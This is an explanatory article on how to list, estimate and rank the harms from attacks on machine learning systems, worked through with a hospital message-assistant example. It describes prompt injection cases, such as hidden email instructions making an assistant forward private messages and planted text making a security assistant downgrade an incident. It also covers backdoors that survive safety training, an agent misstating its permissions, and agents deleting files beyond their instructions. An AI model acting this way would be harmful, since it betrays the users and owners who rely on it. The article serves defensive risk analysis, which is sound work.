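# Harms from attacks on machine learning systems: how to list, estimate and rank them

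## Attacks on machine learning and the harms that follow

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples. Mail services use it to sort spam, banks use it to flag odd payments, and carmakers use it to recognise road signs. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system fail, leak information, or serve someone other than its owner and users.

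*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It traces attacks on the training of spam filters back to 2008 and counts more than 11,000 papers on the field between 2021 and July 2024. It sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It deliberately does not cover how an organisation should decide what to do about them. An analyst who has to make that decision needs the taxonomy's vocabulary and also a way to connect an attack on a model to a loss that a person or organisation suffers.

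### How the systems learn and work

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of the field, write a model as a function h_θ(x). Here x is the input, say the words of an email, and θ stands for the parameters, a set of adjustable numbers. In the training stage a learning algorithm works through n examples, usually with the right answer y attached to each, and adjusts θ to make the average error small:

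average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(h_θ(x_i), y_i)

Engineers then test the model on examples they held back from training. During deployment, the parameters normally stay fixed while the model computes answers for new inputs, though some systems keep learning from those inputs.

A model can score very well on average and still be wildly wrong on inputs that almost never occur. Testing it on more ordinary examples will not reveal these errors, and attackers look for the inputs that cause them. Training and testing also assume that deployment inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Papernot and colleagues argue that most attacks work by breaking that assumption, either during training or afterwards.

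Predictive systems return a label or a number, such as "spam" or a credit score, while generative systems produce new text, images or sound. Predictive systems still made up most industrial uses when Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025. Generative systems bring extra trouble because one developer trains a large general model, often on text from across the internet, and other firms build products on it. A flaw that someone plants early on can therefore reach many products whose makers never saw the training data.

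Large language models, the generative systems that work with text, receive all their input as one stream of text. This includes the product maker's standing instructions, the user's question, and any relevant documents or web pages the software may add. Because instructions have no separate channel, a sentence in a retrieved web page can work as a command.

An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses a tool to turn the output into an action (such as searching the web, sending an email or running code), and feeds the result into the next prompt. Someone who manipulates an agent can make it take actions with whatever permissions it has, rather than just produce bad text as a plain chatbot would.

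### Kinds of attack

Evasion means altering an input to a deployed model so that the model misjudges it. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) altered a photograph of a Georgetown University building in ways a person would hardly notice. An image classifier had labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence, but it labelled the altered version a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Every version of the attack took 20 lines of code or fewer, though Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier to work with.

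Poisoning is tampering with the training data or the model itself so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Lohn gives the example of an attacker who spreads harmless code that resembles the malware he plans to release later, so that an antivirus program that uses machine learning comes to treat the shared features as safe. A backdoor is a response planted by poisoning that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Researchers have shown that some backdoors survive further training by the firm that adopts the model, including safety training.

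Extraction attacks recover training data, or a working copy of the model, from a deployed model. Researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models, starting from a single sentence. The results that Vassilev and colleagues collect rule out exact copies of a model in general, so an attacker settles for a model that gives much the same answers. In membership inference, a weaker form of extraction, the attacker learns only that a certain person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, that is enough to reveal that the person has the disease.

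Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its owner's instructions. For example, a hidden instruction in an email might cause a mail assistant to forward private messages to a stranger. The injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing to the model. A jailbreak is a direct attempt to get past the developer's limits on the model's output. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in a document or web page, and the user is often the victim.

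Finally, an attacker can try to exhaust a service by making the model spend so much computing on some requests that other people wait or get no response. A short instruction in a web page can make a chatbot do a long, pointless task before it answers. Vassilev and colleagues call inputs that increase a model's computing time and power consumption "energy-latency attacks".

These names describe techniques, and the same technique can have different consequences. The same taxonomy lists prompt injection under four goals: stopping a service, corrupting its output, exposing private information, and getting forbidden material from the service.

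### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. Few real attackers start with this much knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand less informed ones. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. For example, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters, or know both but lack the training data.

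An attack built against one model often works on another, so a person with no access to the target can practise on a similar model that is free to download. Lohn notes that making an unseen classifier wrong is fairly easy, but making it give a particular wrong answer takes more information about it. Extraction also helps attackers, because an approximate copy of the model turns a black-box attacker into a grey-box one, and this is often why thieves want the copy.

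Papers also differ in what they call "white-box". Papernot and colleagues apply the term even to an attacker with only some inside information, while the NIST taxonomy requires all of it. A reader told that an attack "succeeds 90% of the time" therefore needs the threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can access and wants. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, argues that a success rate is meaningful only under a stated threat model. The rate at which a backdoor produces the attacker's chosen action and the rate at which a printed patch spoils a robot's task measure different risks, so they should not be ranked against each other.

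### From attack to harm

A success rate, even with its threat model attached, usually describes what happened to the model. An analyst needs to follow the event further:

attack → technical effect → effect on the surrounding system → harm

The technical effect is what the attack does to the model or its software, such as a wrong label or a leaked file. The surrounding system is everything that acts on the output, including other software, machinery and staff. Harm, or impact, is what people or organisations lose as a result.

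Published work does not always distinguish technical effects from harms. *FRAME* (2025), a method for scoring the risk of attacks on machine learning, lists among its "impacts" an incorrect output for chosen inputs, an attacker's inference about who was in the training data, and increased use of computing resources. All of these are technical effects. An incorrect output may harm no one, although extra computing does immediate harm because someone has to pay for it.

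*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) distinguishes a system's computing resources, the behaviour its learned model produces, and its operational objective, which is the outcome the system exists to secure. Its main example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant then marks a serious incident as minor, so no human analyst sees it. The attacker has not broken into a server or stolen a password, but the assistant has failed at the job the company bought it to do. The paper counts a model error as a successful attack only if an attacker has a feasible way to cause it and the resulting behaviour violates an objective. The size of the loss also depends on what happens afterwards. If a colleague reviews the minor alerts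 that afternoon, the loss may be only a few hours' delay.

Take one misread input and follow it through two systems. A spammer rewords an advertisement until the filter labels it legitimate. The technical effect is one wrong label. The mail program puts the message in the inbox, the recipient sees a pitch for cheap watches, and deletes it. The harm is a second or two of someone's time. (The same wrong label on a forged invoice could cost a good deal more, so even one filter has more than one chain.)

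If an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, the vision model in a self-driving car may label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. Someone may die if the car then drives into a busy junction. Lohn points out that the car may still stop because its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, because its designers have ruled out crossing a blind junction at speed, or because a human driver brakes. The attack causes harm only if all of these safeguards fail, which can happen if the attacker defeats several components or finds one on which the rest depend.

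Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the sticker fools the vision model on 80 of every 100 passes, the car's other systems fail to stop it on 5 of those 80, and another vehicle is close enough to hit in one in 20 of those failures. The attack then fools the model on 80% of passes and causes a crash on one pass in 400.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that all existing studies of attacks that hide objects from a car's perception had tested only the targeted component, not the whole driving system. It then measured whether the published stop-sign attacks led to traffic violations. It found that the earlier designs made unrealistic assumptions about how large the sign appears to the camera and did not account for how the vehicle moves or what the rest of its software does. An attack designed with the whole system in view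 raised the violation rate by around 70%. The older figures were therefore poor evidence of danger on the road, but the rest of the car also provides less protection against an attacker who has studied it. Even the violation rate does not measure injuries, because a violation does not always cause one.

### Risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a framework that the institute is now revising, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It counts harm to individuals, communities, organisations, society and the environment. NIST's *risk*, a glossary page that gathers definitions from dozens of security publications, mostly uses the same two elements, describing risk as "typically a function of" adverse impact and likelihood.

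A function of the two need not be their product. Multiplying is the simplest choice, and it gives an analyst one number to compare:

expected loss = likelihood × loss from one successful attack

Likelihood here means the chance of a successful attack of one kind in a year, or the expected number of such attacks, which can exceed one. A film recommender may be quite easy to manipulate but still carry little risk because, as Lohn observes, hardly anyone has a reason to manipulate it.

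Multiplying likelihood by harm hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones. Ten thousand spam messages a year at $1 each have an expected annual loss of $10,000, the same as a $10 million crash that happens once in a thousand years. A firm can treat the spam as an ordinary running cost, but the crash might put it out of business, and no sum of money can describe a family's loss from a death. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to bear, and of which sort. It also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use, as in the stop-sign problem.

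Much of the same harm can happen without an attacker. A vision model may miss a stop sign because of low sun. Twitter's software once flagged a post about "strong AI" as misleading information on COVID-19, apparently because it contained the word "oxygen". An agent may also exceed its instructions and delete files without any outsider having planted a command. These problems differ from attacks, even where the injured party cannot tell the difference. Attackers can study a system and adapt, so past frequency is a fair guide to accidents but not to attacks. An agent that exceeds its instructions has no outside attacker whose motives or budget an analyst could estimate. Some precautions, such as limiting what an agent may do without a person's approval, help in every case, but the estimates have to be separate.

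To assess attacks, the analyst starts by listing the harms that could follow from the particular system, because a harm missing from the list will get neither an estimate nor a defence. For each harm, she asks who would want it, or want something else that would cause it. She then estimates the loss from one successful attack and the number of successful attacks to expect in a year. That number depends partly on what an attempt costs the attacker. She uses these estimates to rank the threats before asking which defences are worth their cost.

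## Making the list of possible harms

An analyst can start from the many lists that companies, public bodies and academics have published of what can go wrong with machine learning. Most of these lists contain attacks, or the effects of attacks on a model. Fewer contain harms such as injuries, debts and fines. Anyone who copies or combines these lists needs to know whether each entry is an attack, an effect on a model or a harm.

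### Lists of what happens to the system

Security specialists traditionally judge a system by its confidentiality (only authorised people can see what is inside), integrity (only they can change it) and availability (they can use it when they need it). *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) labels 11 kinds of deliberate attack with the property that each one damages, and lists six kinds of accidental failure separately. In seven of the 11, the attacker sends queries or contributes data with no more access than an ordinary user has, so a hospital that listed only break-ins would miss them.

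An attack's label is a poor guide to the harm it can do, though. Siva Kumar and colleagues' entry on poisoning cites an experiment on a model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers added malicious examples at a rate of 8%, and the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. The doses existed only in a dataset, and nobody took them. The same entry covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned offensive language from users on Twitter. Both cases are labelled "integrity", although a wrong dose of warfarin can kill, whereas Tay embarrassed Microsoft.

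In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" to cover both personal data and secrets about the model. A stolen patient file and a copied model therefore fall under the same heading, although they harm different people. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which someone gets around a developer's limits on harmful uses. Its index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which are a way into a system and could lead to any of the other violations.

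Winder, Jubinski and colleagues (2021), in *Odyssey*, a report from the US research organisation MITRE, come closer to listing consequences. They observe that software has many weaknesses but that exploiting them leads to only a few kinds of result, and that attacks on machine learning lead to the same ones. So they match each attack to results already named in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. They match poisoning to "modify data" and evasion to "hide activities". Evasion can also let the attacker "bypass protection mechanisms" if the deceived model was guarding something. Queries that extract a model's secrets lead to "read data", and inputs that take very long to process lead to a denial of service.

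One of their examples shows that this approach doesn't capture how serious a harm is. Security researchers got malware past Cylance, an antivirus product that uses machine learning, by adding strings of text that left the malware's behaviour unchanged. The label "hide activities" describes the result correctly, but the malware could go on to delete a teenager's homework or a hospital's files. Winder and colleagues leave risk out of their report because it depends on the setting.

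Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their faults, has written lists for agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, divides a table of 27 failure modes into security failures and safety failures. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines security failures as losses of confidentiality, availability or integrity. Safety failures often harm users or society. A single attack can belong to both categories. For example, "Prioritization leading to user safety issues" counts as a safety failure, but an outsider who tricks an agent into sending a sick person to the back of the queue has also violated the agent's integrity. The paper also lists eight effects, including "agent denial of service", "incorrect decision-making" and "user harm". These overlap too, since a user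 may be harmed because the agent stopped working or made a bad decision.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of tests on working agents:

- plug-ins and other outside components that carry hidden instructions
- instructions that look like part of the job but redirect the agent's goal
- an agent that misstates its identity or permissions to another agent
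- commands concealed in what an agent sees on a screen
- material introduced early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools
- disclosure of the agent's internal workings

All seven describe mechanisms, and none identifies who would lose what. Microsoft's note on disclosure explains why a list of mechanisms cannot supply that: similar technical effects can cause different harms in different systems. When a plain chatbot reveals its standing instructions, the damage is mostly to its maker's reputation. But an agent that reveals the same kind of detail may show an attacker which tools it has and what triggers a request for human approval, and the attacker can use both in the next attempt.

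### Lists of what people lose

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists the losses from an attack before scoring an organisation's defences. The attack impacts it lists are loss of life, damage to infrastructure, financial and reputational loss, regulatory fines and intense media scrutiny. It lists "attack cost" separately, meaning the victim's later costs: repairs, revenue lost during downtime, missed business, departing customers, a lower market value, and fees and fines from lawsuits and regulators.

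The difference in timing is worth keeping, because an analyst who looks only at the first week after an attack will miss the customers who leave over the following year. But some harms can be counted twice. Fines appear in both of Breier's lists, lost revenue is also a financial loss, and a fall in a company's market value partly reflects investors' expectations of all the other costs.

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Since September 2025 it has graded the evidence for each technique, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). One entry, MITRE's *External Harms*, separates harm to the organisation (financial or reputational), to its users and to the general public. This improves on the lists of properties because it asks who suffers. But the labels mix what is lost ("financial") with who loses it ("user"), so the harm to a patient who pays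 for a wasted journey fits both.

ATLAS also lists these harms alongside techniques that cause them. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists "Cost Harvesting", which means running up the victim's computing bill, as an impact. Its definition already includes financial harm, so an analyst who works through the catalogue could count the same bill twice.

Lists that developers build on ATLAS can depart from its definitions, as the one for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, does. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* puts the running of unauthorised commands on a user's computer under the ATLAS technique Erode AI Model Integrity. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* defines that technique as degrading a model's performance so that people lose confidence in it over time. OpenClaw also lists resource exhaustion and reputation damage alongside unauthorised commands, which might cause either.

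The broadest list of actual harms is not specific to attacks. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. They deliberately kept harms apart from causes, and arrived at nine types:

- loss of autonomy
- physical harm
- psychological harm
- reputational harm
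- financial and business harm
- harm to human rights and civil liberties
- societal and cultural harm
- political and economic harm
- environmental harm

They divide these types into 69 specific harms, and they record whether each harm in an incident actually happened or was only likely.

Abercrombie and colleagues also compared their list with eight others. Of the nine lists, counting their own, seven include physical harm but only four include reputational harm, so what an analyst looks for depends partly on which list they use. Their own list helps analysts avoid overlooking harms, but it is a poor basis for adding up losses, because the specific harms can overlap and one incident can cause many of them. If an attack makes many people ill, for example, an analyst using the taxonomy would record worse personal health as a physical harm and damage to public health as a societal one. Both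 entries are useful for describing the incident, but adding their costs together would count the same illnesses twice.

European law has a shorter list. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
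- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition requires both an event and an outcome. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* reports that the draft guidance gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as examples of the event. None of them would be a serious incident without one of the listed outcomes. The word "indirectly" matters because any injury a message assistant causes to a patient will come through something that a person did or failed to do.

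The definition sets a threshold for reporting, so it doesn't cover every harm an analyst should list. It leaves out small losses, however often they happen, and most of a company's own losses. It is also hard to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. Marking the harms that might qualify is still useful, because the provider of a high-risk system would have between two and 15 days to report one, depending on its severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025).

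### Double counting and gaps

Suppose an analyst merges these sources into one list: evasion, prompt injection, data leak, outage, financial loss, reputational damage, loss of life. Evasion is an attack, its technical effect is a misjudged input, and loss of life is a harm that might follow. An analyst who treats these entries as alternatives will count some losses more than once and leave others out.

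Some invented figures show the double counting. A clinic expects one attack every ten years in which planted instructions make its software leak patient files. Each attack would cost $350,000 in investigation, letters to patients and fines, plus $50,000 in lost business when the news gets out. The total is $400,000, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year.

The analyst enters $400,000 against prompt injection and $400,000 against data leak, since both descriptions fit the attack. She also enters $350,000 against financial loss and $50,000 against reputational damage. Her list now shows $1.2 million for one attack, or $120,000 a year, which is three times the correct figure. Worse, the ranking is also wrong, because an attack that matches four entries looks more serious than an equally costly one that matches only one.

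Gaps are harder to notice. The analyst may cross out "loss of life" because the clinic's software only sorts messages, and dismiss "evasion" because the examples she has read involve spam. Each decision seems sensible on its own, but if someone tricks the software into marking a message about chest pain as routine, the patient may die waiting for an answer. Nothing on the list would have prompted her to connect the two entries.

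Safety Margins' essay *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* recommends recording the cause, the event and the impact of each incident separately. In its examples, a prompt injection is a cause, an unauthorised transaction is an event and a financial loss is an impact. The same separation works for attacks that have not happened yet, but the analyst also needs to know who would bear the loss.

### A grid of effects and losers

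The analyst can list possible harms in a grid. Each row is a technical effect, such as "patients' records reach an outsider", and each column is a group of people who might suffer. ATLAS's division into the organisation, its users and everyone else is a reasonable start for the columns. In each cell, the analyst writes what that group would lose if the effect occurred, or writes "nothing" and gives a reason.

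The grid leaves out attack techniques because different techniques can cause the same harm. Prompt injection, a stolen password or a bribed clerk could each expose the same records to the same people, and the harm to patients would be the same. The analyst considers techniques later, when estimating how often each event will happen and working out what would prevent it.

The losses in a row belong to one event, so the analyst adds them together and counts the event once. Payments between the parties can lead her to count the same loss twice. If a hospital pays an injured patient $100,000 for lost earnings, the payment moves that loss from the patient's column to the hospital's, so she should enter it in only one of them. An analyst who counts only the hospital's losses can enter the payment, but she should then say that her total excludes patients' uncompensated losses.

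A technical effect needs two rows when it leads to quite different losses or passes through different safeguards, because the estimates will differ. If the same event always produces two effects, they belong in one row.

### The hospital's message assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant built on a language model to handle messages that patients send through its website. Patients can attach photographs, letters and test results. The assistant reads the message and attachments, looks up the patient's record, drafts a reply and ranks the message by urgency. Nurses work through the queue in that order. The assistant sends routine replies, such as appointment times, by itself. A nurse must approve any reply about treatment, and a doctor must approve any prescription.

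The hospital paid a firm to adapt a general language model to its past messages, and owns the result. Each month the hospital trains the model further on new messages and on staff corrections to the drafts.

An attacker can register as a patient, use a real patient's password, or plant instructions in a document that a patient forwards in good faith, all without breaking into any of these systems. The rows of the list are for harms, so the analyst leaves these methods out. To find the harms, the analyst goes through each of the assistant's tasks and asks what an attacker could make go wrong.

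Because the assistant looks up records, it might reveal them to the wrong person. A manipulated draft might approve drugs for someone who should not have them, or it might give a patient false advice. The ranking might put an urgent message near the bottom of the queue. Finally, there is the service as a whole, which an attacker could stop, copy or gradually spoil. That makes seven rows:

| Technical effect | What patients lose | What the hospital and its staff lose | What others lose | Name of the harm |
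|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' records reach an outsider | Privacy; money, if a thief uses their identity or blackmails them | Cost of investigation, letters to patients, fines | Privacy of relatives whom the records mention | Stolen records |
| A draft approves drugs for someone not entitled to them | Accuracy of their records, if the attacker uses a real patient's name | Cost of the drugs or of an inquiry; a doctor's good standing | An insurer's money; the health of people who buy the drugs | Prescription fraud |
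| A reply contains false medical advice | Health, if they take the wrong treatment or none | Staff time, legal costs | Time and earnings of relatives who care for them | False advice to patients |
| The model ranks an urgent message low | Health or life, through late treatment | Legal costs, distress among staff | A family's support | Urgent message ranked low |
| The assistant stops or slows down | Time; sometimes health | Overtime, extra computing costs | Time at nearby clinics that take the overflow | Outage |
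| An outsider obtains a working copy of the model | Nothing directly | Part of the value of its investment | Nothing directly | Theft of the model |
| The model makes slightly more errors each month | Time, and health in a few cases | Time spent repairing the model and redoing its work; patients' trust | Confidence in similar assistants elsewhere | Slow loss of accuracy |

The names in the last column are shorthand. For example, an outage is strictly a technical effect, but "outage" here stands for everything people lose during one.

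Prescription fraud and false advice both begin with a bad draft. They have separate rows because the fraudster needs a doctor's approval to get drugs to use or sell, whereas false advice has to get past a nurse and injures the patient who reads it. The approval step offers only partial protection in both cases. In its year of tests, Microsoft found that the most consistently exploited weakness was that human approval could be bypassed, partly because people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully.

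A low ranking can do harm even if every reply is perfect. The assistant may draft a reply telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, but the draft may then wait until evening for a nurse to approve it. The harm comes entirely from the delay, so a hospital that checked only the wording of its replies would miss this attack.

A flood of requests, one of the methods in MITRE's *Denial of AI Service*, would increase the hospital's computing bill and keep patients waiting. Since one flood causes both harms, the higher bill goes in the outage row.

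If a thief uses the stolen model to prepare other attacks, the losses from those attacks already have their own rows. The analyst should not add them to the theft row, but should raise her estimate of how often the later attacks will succeed. If someone extracts patients' details from the model, the harm belongs under stolen records, whether or not he also copied the model.

Slow loss of accuracy is the easiest of the seven to overlook, because an analyst who thinks only of incidents with a date and a time will miss it. Breier and colleagues point out that a model's success rate never reaches 100%, and that an attacker may try to lower it without anyone noticing. At the hospital, he could send misleading messages for months, knowing that some would end up in the training data. He wants the accumulated errors to convince patients and staff that the hospital cannot run its own systems. MITRE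 notes that a victim of such an attack may waste money on repairs and on doing the work by hand.

The EU definition would probably cover a death that followed a low ranking, and it might cover stolen records if the theft involved a breach of the hospital's duties under privacy law. It would be hard to apply to the theft of the model unless a regulator treated a copied model as serious harm to property. The hospital should still list the model theft, because the loss is real even if the law does not require a report.

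### Signs of a bad list

The quickest test for overlap is to ask whether one entry could cause another. If "data leak" can cause "reputational damage", they are probably stages of one event and should share a row. A few pairs belong in separate rows even though one can cause the other. For example, theft of the model can lead to false advice, but each can also happen without the other, and the analyst has already decided where to record the losses.

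An entry that doesn't say who is harmed is another warning sign. "Model integrity violated" could describe the misranked chest pain or a misspelt greeting. The opposite fault is an entry that names a harm but no event, such as "reputational damage", which would fit a bank or an airline equally well. Without an event, the analyst cannot estimate how often the harm will happen. The hospital's grid lists lost trust as a result of particular events.

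Blank cells may also be oversights, because people who build a system tend to fill in their own organisation's column first and may never get to the neighbouring clinics. The nine types of harm that Abercrombie and colleagues describe can help the analyst check the cells that are already filled in. Psychological harm, for instance, is easy to forget in the row for stolen records. A patient may suffer badly from knowing that a thief has read her psychiatric notes, even if the thief never uses them.

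No check can prove that a list is complete. Abercrombie and colleagues quote the UN's AI advisory board, which called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand". The hospital's task is easier because its list covers one system with known tasks and users. A longer list may still be incomplete, and it needs more estimates. The hospital has to estimate loss and likelihood for each row, so seven rows require 14 estimates. A row for each of the 69 specific harms would require 138, most of which would be guesses.

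A sound list should also stay fairly stable when researchers publish new attacks. None of Microsoft's seven additions of 2026 requires a new row in the grid, although several might make an existing harm more likely. For example, commands hidden in an attached photograph would give an attacker another way to obtain records or plant false advice, but the grid already includes both harms. An agent that lies to other agents about its permissions is no concern for now, since the hospital has only one agent. New powers for the assistant can create new harms, however. If the hospital later lets it move appointments, someone could sell earlier places on the waiting list for operations, and the grid will need an eighth row.

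## Working out what the attacker is after

Somebody could probably cause any of the seven harms on the hospital's list with enough effort, so the analyst now has to ask who would make that effort and what they would gain. An attacker's endgame is the outcome they ultimately want from the attack. A spammer's endgame is a sale, so they don't care how the filter labels their message as long as someone reads it and buys the product.

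An attack that serves nobody's goal is unlikely, however well it works in a laboratory. Researchers publish attacks to show that they are possible, but a thief needs to gain something from them. Ranking threats by their success rates in papers would therefore mostly reflect what researchers find interesting.

### Motives and attackers

Breier and colleagues list attackers' motives as financial gain, industrial espionage, sabotage of critical infrastructure, personal revenge, and outrage or fame. They also sort attackers by their means. Recreational attackers have few technical resources, while hacktivists (people who attack for a cause) passionately pursue particular targets. Organised criminals have significant resources, and state-sponsored groups have nearly unlimited ones.

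Knowing the motive helps the analyst predict when an attacker will give up. A criminal gang will usually abandon a plan that costs more than it earns. A hacktivist may spend months on an attack that earns nothing. A man who wants revenge on his former wife, who is a patient, will not settle for harming a different patient. States can try many kinds of attack at once, so they may still use the more expensive ones when a cheaper one exists.

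These categories omit employees, who already have access that an outsider would have to steal, and ordinary users, who may want better treatment than the rules give them. A hospital has many of both. A patient who exaggerates his symptoms to get a quicker reply probably wouldn't call himself an attacker, but he is trying to make the system serve him at other patients' expense.

### Working back from the outcome

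The analyst starts with the outcome the attacker wants and works backwards, noting what has to happen just before each step. At each step, she asks whether the attacker needs to attack the model at all.

A prescription fraudster, for example, wants tablets to sell. A pharmacy will dispense them only on a valid prescription, which a doctor has to approve. At this hospital, the doctor works from the assistant's draft. The fraudster could avoid the assistant by robbing the pharmacy, forging a prescription, stealing a doctor's password or lying about his pain at an appointment. Manipulating the assistant gets him only a draft, but the attack stays on the list because it takes a few messages from an account that any patient can open, and a busy doctor may approve a draft that describes the drug as a routine repeat.

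Sometimes working backwards reveals that an attacker would need so much access that he could skip the attack. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a paper presented at a major security conference in 2023. That paper described how a hospital nurse or doctor could improperly read a patient's file without triggering the model that monitors for such access, by making a series of other requests to disguise the one he wants. The 2023 paper assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. If he also saw the whole access log, the success rate was 77% for the request he wanted and 100% for the covering requests. With only part of the log, the rates fell to 70% and 25%.

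Even the partial log gave the attacker more information than a doctor would have. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that 30% of a week's log would be about 24,700 requests, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140. The comparison is rough because one patient can account for several requests. To get the rest, the attacker would need help from the hospital's IT staff, who could bypass the model entirely.

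Eykholt and colleagues suggest asking three questions about any published attack. What does the attacker need beforehand? If the attacker has it, does that suggest a larger security problem, such as weak passwords or a data leak? Do ordinary security measures already deal with that problem? For example, a better model for spotting odd requests will not protect a hospital whose IT staff are helping a thief.

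An attacker who has an easier route than the model can still cause the harm. The hospital therefore has to guard against a clerk who sells records, but that threat is no reason to spend money on protecting the model.

### Easier routes and unsatisfied attackers

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations have no immediate need for robust models, meaning models that are hard to manipulate. Part of their argument is a model of costs, which is relevant to choosing defences. They also give reasons to doubt that anyone would carry out a published attack. The attacker may have an easier alternative, or a successful attack may not get him what he wanted. It also matters whether the attack has ever happened outside a study.

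Raff and colleagues use medical imaging as an example of an attack that has an easier alternative. Researchers have shown that altering a scan can change a model's diagnosis from benign to cancer, or the reverse. In a hospital, the attacker would have to get access to the image and change it without anyone noticing. Raff and colleagues argue that altering the patient's medical record would achieve the same result with much less effort.

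This argument is convincing for an outsider who wants to hurt a patient, but less so when the attacker supplies the scan. For example, a dishonest clinic might send images to an insurer that uses a model to decide whether to pay for an operation. The clinic can alter its own images without breaking into anything, and a false entry in the record may not help if the model uses only the image. The analyst therefore has to compare routes for a particular attacker with particular access, because the easiest route for one attacker may be unavailable to another.

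The face-hiding hat is an attack that could work without getting the attacker what he wants. Researchers printed a distorted pattern on paper and stuck it to a hat, which stopped a face recognition model from identifying the wearer. In their own tests, the pattern worked much less well on other recognition models. A person checking the images could also crop out the sticker. Raff and colleagues point out that anyone who sees such an obvious sticker will know the wearer is trying to hide. Someone who wants to pass through a station unnoticed in winter would be better off covering his face with a scarf.

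In their third example, researchers copied a machine translation model by sending it sentences and training a new model on the replies. The copy matched the original's performance, but only for one pair of languages. Commercial services offer more than 100 languages, and 100 languages form 4,950 pairs:

(100 × 99) / 2 = 4,950

A thief who wanted the whole product would have to repeat the work about 5,000 times and collect real sentences for every language. Raff and colleagues conclude that he might as well build his own translator. He would also avoid legal trouble and would not be limited to a copy that can at best match the original.

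The argument that stealing a model isn't worthwhile assumes that the thief wants to compete with the whole service. A firm that translates only contracts between English and Korean might be satisfied with a model for that one language pair. A thief may also accept a copy slightly behind the original if he avoids most of the cost of developing it. The argument is therefore strongest where building a rival is cheap, or where the thief needs everything the original can do.

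Few real attacks are on record. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that people had presented as practical or real, drawn mainly from MITRE's ATLAS. They labelled three as coming from academic experiments. In three more, an outsider told the company about a weakness that criminals may never have used. The other two were a fraud that used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a Chinese tax office's face check, and Google's accusation, which Microsoft disputed, that Microsoft's Bing had copied its search results.

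These eight cases are weak evidence about how often people abuse machine learning systems, because Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, including the one on Tay. Those attacks matter just as much to an analyst, since the harm doesn't depend on whether the attacker used an algorithm. A lack of recorded attacks also means little for a new kind of product, because there has been no time for a record to form, as when a hospital is among the first to let a language model rank its messages.

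### How attackers behave in practice

Many published attacks use gradients. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if the attacker altered each part of the input slightly, so he can use it to calculate the most damaging small change. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers outside universities seldom compute them. The team included people who worked at Meta and at the security firm Norton.

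Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that they could trace to gradient calculations or to the finely altered inputs known as adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its working detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect people's passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers had known for decades.

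The team concedes that it cannot prove that attackers never compute gradients. Its sample of 9,000 contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Reported incidents have a similar gap, since a fraudster who gets past a model has no reason to explain how he did it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it is not an independent check.

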